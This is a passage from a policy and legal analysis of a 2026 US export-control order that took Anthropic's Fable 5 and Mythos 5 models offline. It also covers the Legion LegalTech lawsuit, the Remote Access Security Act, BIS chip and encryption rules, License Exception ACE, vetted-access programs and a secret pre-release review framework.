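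The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request and how much the method let people do. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global reports that he credited such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The government released no test results in June that would let outsiders judge which account was right.

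Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. His comment made the order look less like a neutral security decision, though it does not prove that Commerce acted out of hostility.

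### The two provisions in the letter

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Using the first provision may require more steps than Commerce took. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the same section requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler replied in July that no interagency review was necessary, but he was referring to "is informed" letters in general. His answer may be adequate for the second provision, but it does not settle what the first one requires.

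The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports. To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item does not have to be on the control list, so Commerce could use this provision even though it had never enforced the entry for model weights.

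Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis. The order's scope is harder to justify, because the provision is about particular users in particular countries and the order covered every foreign person everywhere, including a nurse in Norway and an Anthropic engineer from India. Mayer Brown says the government had never before used these grounds for a worldwide requirement of this kind. Just Security notes that "is informed" letters usually name particular buyers.

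The government could answer that the provision is about the risk of diversion, and that diversion usually goes through a third country. Exporters of advanced chips worry about resellers in other countries for this reason. A Russian intelligence officer could also easily have opened an account in the name of a Norwegian nurse. If Anthropic could not identify its users, a ban limited to military-intelligence officers would have stopped only officers who identified themselves.

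This argument is reasonable, but it goes too far. The same officer could use the name of a nurse in Ohio, yet the order did not restrict American users. Anthropic cut them off only because it could not tell them apart from foreign users. If uncertainty about identity justifies a ban on all foreign persons, it would also justify a ban on Americans, which would no longer be an export control.

### Is a reply an export?

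Both provisions apply only if someone exports or transfers something. Lutnick's letter covered sending a model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign person, including one inside the United States.

The deemed export rule gave the government a strong argument for covering foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. But Lutnick exempted these employees two weeks later, and they had never been the source of the public concern.

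The argument is much weaker for customers. When a person in Toronto sends a prompt, the weights stay where they are and only the answer crosses the border. For a customer inside the United States, the question is whether the reply "releases" the model. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

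Commerce's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to working backward from object code to something like the source code. A skilled engineer can do that, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. If handing over a program is not a release even though the recipient could reconstruct its source code through slow and difficult work, it is hard to see why answering a question should be a release because the user could distill the model.

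That comparison works only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. But a foreign customer of Anthropic gets less than someone who buys a compiled program, because the customer does not receive even the object code.

BIS's guidance also favored Anthropic. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS took a related position on hosted software: no export occurred when a company let foreigners use software on a US server, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency can change its interpretation of its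 own rules, but Commerce announced no change, and companies had built a large international industry around the existing interpretation.

The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, because so many people used the models. This seems doubtful, because the exclusion covers material that people can obtain and freely pass on, and Anthropic's customers received answers, not copies of the models.

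Sanctions law would not have been a clearly better basis either. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia reach further in one respect, because they already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind them protects "informational materials" and gives Treasury no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

### Controlling the answers

The condition about "controlled technology" in BIS's guidance leaves the government one argument. If an answer contains information necessary for a controlled item, the user has received controlled technology, even if the model stayed on a server. Rozenshtein thinks officials were clearly trying to keep certain dangerous answers from foreign users, such as ones that would help with cyberattacks. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading of the order, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI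 models in general.

One entry on the control list that could apply is 4E001.c, which controls technology for developing intrusion software. If Fable wrote a foreign criminal a detailed private guide to building a working exploit, the entry might well cover that guide.

But this theory would support a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A user who asks the model to explain a poem or write a contract receives nothing on the control list. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items they would help people make. To justify that requirement by the models' answers, Commerce would have to argue that any user might at some point obtain a controlled answer. That is close to the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

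The government could still have defended a complete ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. That defense would have depended on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. A court would have needed technical evidence to decide, and no court got that far.

### For and against the order

The order could still have been a good idea despite its weak legal theory. Hoefer makes a serious case that governments should act quickly, because they cannot call back a dangerous ability once it has spread. If officials wait until they can prove that a model gives attackers something new, the attackers may already have it. Both models were offline within hours of Lutnick's letter.

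Anthropic's own statements support this case. It had warned in April that Mythos was too risky to distribute widely, and it accepted that someone would probably find a broad way around Fable's safeguards eventually. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should have the power to block a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous. And if Sacks was right that the company had turned down a request to fix the problem, officials had few other legal tools, because Congress had passed no law that let them order the recall of an AI model.

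Anthropic objected that the order was disproportionate because other companies' models could do the same things. It said that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases by all the leading developers, since no company could make its safeguards perfect. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 supporting Anthropic's position. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* put the number of signers at more than 120. The signers asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risks. Many signers probably wanted to use the models themselves, though that also put them in a good position to judge how useful the models were.

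Hoefer traces the disagreement to two standards a government might apply. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if competitors' models have it too. The 2025 entry for model weights used the first standard by exempting models no better than the best published one. Lutnick did not say in his letter which standard he was using, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The second standard is much easier to apply because officials only have to test one model. Hoefer worries that agencies will choose it for this reason, whether or not it is the better choice.

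Under the first standard, the order's value depends on whether GPT-5.5 could do what the bypass let people do with Fable. If it could, an attacker who lost Fable could switch to GPT-5.5, and the order did little for security. Defenders would also have lost less, because they could switch too, although they would have had to rebuild their tools. If Fable and Mythos were far ahead of other models, the order kept more from attackers but also did more harm to defenders. The critics therefore can't easily argue both that the models were nothing special and that losing them greatly damaged security. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5, however, covered only what the bypass had exposed, not everything the models could do.

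The strongest objection is about procedure. The letter contained no test that Anthropic could pass to get the order lifted, and the four House members had to ask what the criteria were and who would decide. Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe models if it came with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Even a justified order would have left other companies unsure what might lead to an order against them. Kessler seemed to find some of this pressure useful. He told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary framework in the president's June 2 executive order.

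### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated and did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction to suspend the order during the case.

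The complaint claimed that the shutdown was doing the company "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because it was falling behind competitors and could not catch up. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Congress exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so it was probably easier to challenge the order as beyond Commerce's powers than as an unwise use of them.

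Legion was a good plaintiff for testing the broadest part of the order. Its Canadian developers had no apparent connection to military intelligence, and software for managing legal cases is not on any control list. If the government could lawfully cut them off, it could probably cut off any foreign user of any capable model.

No judge ruled on this. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended in a similar way, when the government relaxed its rules before the courts had finished reviewing them. Without a ruling, Commerce can use the same theory again, and the next company to receive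 such a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

### A bill on remote access

Congress had been working on the gap in the law before the order. In December 2025 four senators, two from each party, introduced the Remote Access Security Act. Its sponsors said the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed its own version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee. Neither version had become law when Commerce withdrew its order on June 30.

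Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act were thinking mainly of chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can often rent them in a data center elsewhere. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from late June, describes this as a dangerous loophole and does not rely on the Anthropic order.

Critics of the order cited the bill as evidence that BIS had no power over remote access. The evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt about what existing law covers. The sponsors' wording leaves open whether the existing act covers remote access without mentioning it.

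The bill would help the government with a future order like the one in June. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it would let BIS extend existing controls to remote access if use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would no longer have to argue that a reply releases the model, because using the model from abroad would be enough. But BIS would still need an existing control to extend. The control list has no entry for model weights, so BIS would have to write one or rely again on an end-use rule like the one for military intelligence. The bill also doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be.

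### The November rule on chips

BIS addressed rented chips without waiting for the bill, in a November 2026 rule that also removed the old entry for model weights. The rule requires an exporter to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies based elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent is in one of these places. The limit equals about 2,500 chips that just meet the main speed test for advanced chips, or a smaller number of faster ones.

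Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a language model on 3,000 rented chips in Norway, and the chips just meet the speed test. The firm shipping the chips to the data center needs a license if it knows about the plan. Spreading the work over three linked data centers with 1,000 chips each does not avoid the rule, because linked centers count together, according to Morrison Foerster. Waiting until the chips have arrived does not avoid it either, because the rule also covers a later change of use. But if the company wants the chips only to recommend products to online shoppers, an exemption for commercial recommender systems applies.

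Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may face restrictions on future exports.

The rule avoids the legal problem with the Anthropic order. BIS attaches a condition about remote use to the shipment of the chip to Norway, which was certainly an export, so it does not have to decide whether renting the chip over the internet is also one. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's old exemption for cloud services but does not abolish it.

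The same approach would not work for a model that runs on servers in the United States, because there is no shipment to attach a condition to. It might work if the developer copied the weights to a data center abroad, because that transfer would be an export, and BIS could require a license if certain foreign companies were going to use the model there.

The rule therefore does not restrict most uses of a hosted model. Its limit is based on computing power rather than a model's capabilities, and a person who sends prompts to Fable 5 uses a tiny fraction of the permitted amount. The Bureau of Industry and Security also describes the restrictions as applying to overseas data centers, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent the same chips in Virginia.

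The November rule is also easier to comply with than the June order. A data center operator can find out where a customer large enough to exceed the limit has its headquarters and who owns it, and the rule requires these checks. It also gives companies a numerical limit, a list of countries and 60 days to comment. Much is still open to dispute, including which data centers count as linked. But a company can read the rule and work out whether it probably needs a license, which no other AI developer could do with Lutnick's letter.

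### Who lost access

The biggest practical difference between a hosted model and earlier code is that the provider can end all use of the model. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 on the day it received the letter. In contrast, no order to the developer of the encryption program PGP could have taken back the copies already abroad. The shutdown of Fable 5 stopped people from learning more from the model, but it could not take back what they had learned in the three days after its release.

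The shutdown also cut off many people the government had no reason to fear. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards, was still evaluating the models when it lost access. Some of the engineers Anthropic needed to fix the reported problem may also have been foreign persons. Security teams in allied countries, and American teams the order did not cover, lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Nobody appears to have measured how the eighteen-day loss affected them. In Europe, some lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own.

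The June 26 letter undid some of this damage by approving organizations instead of checking individuals. An approved company could give its foreign employees access to Mythos 5 without asking Commerce about each one. According to Mayer Brown, the first approvals went to American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. This approach could work for a few organizations that Commerce had reviewed beforehand, but not for the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had released Fable 5.

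## Licenses, exemptions and the cost to defenders

In late June 2026, Commerce let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 but kept the order in force for everyone else. BIS had long handled encryption and hacking tools similarly. The control list entries for both cover much ordinary software, so the exceptions largely determine who needs a license.

### Encryption after the 2000 reform

The January 2000 rule greatly widened License Exception ENC, which now covers most encryption exports. After one government technical review, a company could sell its product to private customers in almost any country, whatever the key length. Sales to foreign governments still needed a license unless the product was retail. Sellers had to report many of their later sales. In October 2000, BIS let companies ship to the European Union and several other allies without waiting for the review to finish.

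Under the current version, most companies classify their own products and send BIS a list once a year. For more sensitive products, such as some encryption chips and programmers' toolkits, the company asks BIS for a classification and can start exporting 30 days after submitting the request. The same wait applies to large network equipment, unpublished source code and penetration-testing tools. Sellers of these products must also report sales twice a year, and they still need licenses to sell to many government customers outside a group of allied countries.

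Mass-market products, such as a messaging app that anyone can download and install without help, fall under a separate entry with few license requirements. Since 2021, most of their makers have not had to send the yearly list.

These exemptions let companies comply without investigating every buyer, but they leave the control unable to serve most of its original purpose. License Exception ENC does little to keep strong encryption from private users abroad. The government mainly uses it to learn what companies are selling and to keep a license requirement for sensitive products going to foreign governments.

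### License Exception ACE

BIS tried a similar solution for intrusion software. Its October 2021 rule adopted the Wassenaar entries and created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). BIS first set a start date of January 19, 2022, but the controls took effect on March 7, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the rule "appropriately tailored" in BIS's *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021). The law firm DLA Piper (2021) found ACE "complex and limited in many important ways." Both descriptions are fair, because ACE exempts most legitimate exports but exporters have to answer five questions to find out whether a particular export qualifies.

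An exporter first checks whether the item needs an exception at all. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), an exploit is not a controlled item, even if it is unpublished and ready to run. The rule also doesn't cover published code or a private explanation of a flaw to people who can fix it. A tester who runs a tool on a foreign client's network from a server in the United States has not exported the tool.

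A penetration-testing framework that delivers and directs exploits is controlled. If it encrypts its traffic, as many do, it stays under the encryption entry and its seller uses license exception ENC. Otherwise it falls under 4D004 and the seller uses license exception ACE. A seller could therefore change which exception applied by adding or removing encryption. In 2022 BIS reduced the difference between the two exceptions by barring the use of ENC when the seller knows the tool will be misused (Global Compliance News, 2022).

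The remaining questions in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* concern the recipient. ACE never covers exports to a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea. It also excludes most government users in "Group D" countries, which the United States lists because of concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. The broad definition of a government user includes state research institutes, people acting on a government's behalf, and utilities and airlines in which a government holds at least 25% of the votes.

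In the Group D countries listed for national security reasons or arms embargoes, including China, private users qualify for ACE if they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of American companies. Other private users there qualify only when the export is for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to incidents. Exporters cannot use ACE if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system without permission from its owner or operator.

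Suppose an American company wants to export a private framework that has no encryption, and nothing suggests misuse.

| Recipient | License needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software company in Germany | No | Private user outside Group D |
| State-owned hospital in China | No | ACE favors medical institutions, even state-owned ones |
| State-owned airline in China | Yes | Counts as a government user |
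| Private online retailer in China, for general security | Yes | Private user with no qualifying purpose |
| The same retailer, to respond to a break-in | No | Incident response qualifies |
| Any company in Iran | Yes | ACE does not cover the country |

The bar on misuse applies to much of the spyware trade that prompted the entry. Police who infect a suspect's phone lack the owner's permission that a penetration tester has. By the wording of the exception, an American spyware firm would therefore need a license to sell its system even to German police, although Germany is outside Group D. The human rights groups that criticized the 2015 proposal had asked for a rule that depended more on who the recipient was, and ACE is such a rule.

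ACE is weakest for cooperation with foreign governments. Mayer Brown (2022) explains that it has no general exclusion for vulnerability disclosure or incident response when the user is a Group D government. The exclusion for technology still applies, so an American researcher can explain a flaw to a state-owned internet provider in China, but she needs a license to send it the testing framework that reproduces the attack. Arnold & Porter (2022) describes a narrow exemption for the national incident response teams of countries that BIS places in both Group D and a more trusted group. When BIS wrote the rule, those countries were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.

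In an example from BIS's guidance, an American security specialist plans to train the incident response staff of a corporate partner in a country listed for national security reasons. ACE covers the training. Then the partner mentions that a few local officials will attend, perhaps with consultants who advise their government. The specialist now needs a license, because both the officials and the consultants count as government users. The organizers could exclude them, but then the people who coordinate the country's response to an attack might miss the training.

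### Evidence of the burden

The most concrete evidence of the burden on defenders predates ACE. Google told BIS that the 2015 proposal could force it to apply for thousands, or even tens of thousands, of licenses. Its engineers in many countries discussed flaws by email, chat and bug-tracking systems, so a single investigation could have involved many exports. Google opposed the rule and was predicting its effects, but BIS had confirmed that the proposal covered some private research on exploiting flaws.

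In September 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for breaking into phones. HP would have had to take exploits and explanations of them out of Japan, which had already adopted the 2013 Wassenaar text. The contest's organizer, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent more than $1 million on legal research. If a company with HP's resources found the rules too hard to follow, a small firm or independent researcher would have had even more trouble.

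The 2017 changes and ACE address both examples fairly well. Google's engineers can discuss a flaw to fix it, and contest organizers can pass a winning exploit to the phone's maker. When BIS issued the 2021 rule, it predicted a minimal impact because the scope was so limited, which is plausible but only a prediction. Counting license applications would test it incompletely, because the count would leave out researchers who gave up on a project and companies that paid a lawyer to learn that they needed no license.

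### Vetted access to AI models

AI developers have created their own exemptions for security work. Unlike software exporters, they can monitor how an approved customer uses the tool and cut off the customer's access.

Anthropic first gave about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A small group is easier to supervise and less likely to include an attacker, but limiting access this way leaves most of the world's defenders with weaker tools.

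OpenAI chose a larger group. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people verify their identity to get models that refuse fewer security questions. In April it announced that it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes access tiers, with higher tiers requiring more verification. The highest tier includes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for defensive work such as analyzing a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI at first limited this model to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

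OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user and the safeguards as well as the model, and that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted to replace individual judgments with objective checks that computers could increasingly perform. But verifying someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. A criminal with a clean record or a stolen passport might pass, so the program also depends on monitoring.

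Monitoring can also make access harder for legitimate users. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose data it does not retain and for those who reach its models through another company's platform. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules may therefore have trouble getting the most permissive model, even if nobody doubts the organization's good intentions.

Giving more defenders access to capable models could bring large benefits. OpenAI said that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws in code, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities since its recent launch. That tool is separate from GPT-5.4-Cyber, so the figure does not measure what the vetted program adds, but it suggests that keeping capable models from ordinary developers would leave more serious vulnerabilities unfixed.

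### The June 2 executive order

The government became involved in these choices when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.

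The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, describes the 30 days as coming before public release. Under the order's wording, they come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer.

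The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that joins the framework cannot sue under the order if officials take too long or reject a partner without good reason.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The administration was still designing the framework when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6. About two weeks after Commerce's order against Anthropic, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned a general launch but agreed to begin with around 20 companies on June 26.

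OpenAI and the press described the government's role differently. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation, and Quartz (2026) quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that approval was "customer by customer."

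The government had some reason for concern about GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version of the model, roughly matched Mythos Preview on an exploit-writing test while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found flaws in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and worked out parts of an attack, but did not produce a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks reliably.

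OpenAI complied but said government approval should not become the normal way to release a model, because the process kept the best tools from users, "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them." It accepted the delay as the best route to a general release. The administration cleared that release on July 8, twelve days after the preview began.

Twelve days is a short delay, and it gave OpenAI time to test whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Defenders outside the preview could still use GPT-5.5. The more serious concern is that OpenAI had no published standard to meet and officials had no deadline for deciding, so a similar process could take three months for the next model.

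### What remains secret

The administration finished the framework around the beginning of August. It had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had by then asked for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, complains that large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. Small developers cannot prepare for a review if they don't know its requirements.

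*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. In September, it agreed with the government on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, despite this agreement, the government refused on October 30 to release any of the 30 records it had found.

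Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index of records included with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The first message is dated June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, and the last is dated September 17. The index therefore supports the reports that officials were approving individual partners, and shows that they began about five weeks before the framework was finished.

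The government said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal companies' confidential customer lists. These are reasonable grounds for withholding the details of a hacking test or the name of a power company that is repairing its systems. They are less convincing grounds for withholding the whole framework, because officials could describe how a developer applies, who decides and how long the decision takes without revealing what the test measures.

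### Is it licensing?

Critics with quite different politics have called the system licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. OpenAI had just seen Commerce force Anthropic's models offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

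The Center for American Progress also worried about favoritism. It gave the example of a president who, before an election, secretly names one political party's national committee a trusted partner and leaves out the other's. The group offered no evidence that anything like this had happened. It accepted that a president may sometimes need the power to restrict a dangerous model, but it wanted Congress to provide that power along with disclosure and court review.

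The best counterargument is that a company can legally decline to join the framework. Just Security points out that the June order cites no statute that would support mandatory permits, and expects courts to block any attempt to require them on that basis. But Commerce used export control law to stop Anthropic's models, so a developer that declines still risks a similar letter.

"Licensing" seems a fair word for what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI held back a finished model until officials approved its release. It is too early to call the framework licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

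### Four tests of an exemption

A defender who depends on an exemption needs to know whether the criteria are public, whether anyone can review a refusal, whether foreigners qualify and how long a decision takes.

| System | Public criteria | Review of a refusal | Foreign defenders | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENC | Yes | Appeal within Commerce | Included in most countries | None for most products, 30 days for sensitive ones |
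| ACE | Yes | Appeal within Commerce if it denies a license | Included, except many government teams | None if the exception applies |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic selects participants | No general legal right | Some | Depends on Anthropic |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Published principles and identity checks | No general legal right | Principles do not mention nationality | Principles set no deadline |
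| GPT-5.6 preview | No | No published procedure | Apparently only US companies | 12 days until general clearance |
| June 2026 framework | No | No rights under the order | Unknown | Up to 30 days before partners get access |

The older systems do best on the first two tests. A company that falls outside ACE can find the sentence that excludes it, apply for a license and appeal if Commerce denies it. The regulations call for a decision within 90 days, though officials can pause the clock. Appeals go to a senior official in the same department and rarely to a court, so the protection is modest, but someone must at least review the case again.

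When ACE applies, it is also faster than any of the AI programs, because the exporter makes the decision. BIS can let exporters decide because most recipients of a testing framework pose little risk and the framework resembles others already on the market. Letting developers decide would be riskier for a model far ahead of its competitors, because one wrong decision could give an attacker a new capability. Requiring review before release is easier to justify for such a model, provided the requirement ends once comparable models are widely available.

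Foreign defenders do worst when the newest models come out. According to PPC Land, the European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos only around the start of June, nearly two months after the model's launch. Such delays can also hurt Americans, though officials in Washington may see little reason to hurry on behalf of a hospital in Brussels. Companies in both places run many of the same programs, so a flaw that a Belgian team finds and reports also gets fixed in American hospitals.

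## How long a control can delay others: foreign products, copying and theft

Making a hospital in Brussels wait for a new model is worthwhile only if attackers have to wait too. Code tends to spread eventually, so a sensible way to judge a control is by how many months it delays its targets in getting the same ability.

Three events can end that period. Someone outside the control can build a model that is just as good, copy the first model's abilities by training on its answers, or steal its weights. Whichever happens first sets the limit, and the time officials need to bring the control into force comes off the total:

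protected time = the shortest of (time to build, time to copy, time to steal) − time until the control takes effect

Suppose, for illustration, that an American company finishes a model. From that day, a foreign rival would need ten months to build an equal, seven to copy the model through its answers or fifteen to steal it, and the government would need three to issue a control. Copying is the fastest route, so the control would protect the ability for 7 − 3 = 4 months. Better security against theft would not extend that period, because copying would still come first. Stopping the copying would extend it to 10 − 3 = 7 months. If officials took eight months and did nothing about copying, the result would be 7 − 8 = −1, meaning the control would arrive a month too late.

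The Wassenaar members adopted the intrusion software entries in December 2013, and the United States added them to its rules almost eight years later, in October 2021. Much of that time went into repairing a bad definition, and other members acted sooner. In the example, a control that took eight years would come more than seven years after the copy. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect three days after Fable 5's release.

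The length of the delay also depends on when the control takes effect and who the adversary is. Outsiders can't start copying a model until they can use it, so a control that applies before release postpones copying, while a later one allows copying to start before it takes effect. An intelligence service may be able to steal the weights, but a small-time criminal usually has to wait until somebody publishes a comparable model.

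### Foreign encryption products

Export officials use the term "foreign availability" when a comparable product exists outside a control's reach. Diffie and Landau explain that the dual-use rules took foreign availability into account but the munitions rules did not. While encryption counted as a munition, the government could refuse an export even if the customer would buy the same thing elsewhere.

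Opponents of the controls therefore tried to show how much encryption was available abroad. The company Trusted Information Systems surveyed encryption products from April 1993 to December 1997, and by the end had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the foreign half of the survey for George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists and read trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new products by searching the web.

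One survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain made the most (139), followed by Germany (104). At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than DES, the 56-bit American standard. One of these algorithms, IDEA, had a 128-bit key and came from Switzerland, so an American export ban could not have kept it from foreigners.

The survey is good evidence that strong foreign encryption products existed, but weaker evidence that they were good or that many people used them. It counted each product once, however many customers it had. Some of the researchers had bought or downloaded foreign products and judged them comparable to American ones on average, but the report does not describe a systematic test. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work.

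The government's evidence had problems too. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that customers had no way to judge how strong a product was, so a foreign product labeled "DES" could win a sale even if it was less secure than claimed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a paper objecting that Commerce called American encryption superior based on a classified survey of 28 products. Officials had blacked out the analysis of foreign systems in the public copies.

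Individual companies show the effect of the controls better than the totals do. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers offered. By 1998 a government advisory committee credited it with half of the European market for internet banking software. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that sent the traffic of a 40-bit browser through its own 128-bit encryption, so a bank could get around the American limit without replacing its customers' browsers.

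Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent study. Its panel of sixteen experts included many former officials, and thirteen members received security clearances. Opponents of the controls expected the panel to support the government, but its 1996 report concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, that export policy was holding back strong encryption inside the United States, and that companies should be able to export DES easily.

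But the panel recommended relaxing the controls progressively, without abolishing them, and it called widespread use of encryption "inevitable in the long run". In effect, it treated the controls as a way to manage a transition they could not prevent.

### The case that the encryption controls worked

Diffie and Landau welcomed the end of the controls but still concluded that the policy had succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They judged it by how much of the world's ordinary communication was encrypted, a fraction they still called "minuscule" in 2000, rather than by how many products a determined buyer could find.

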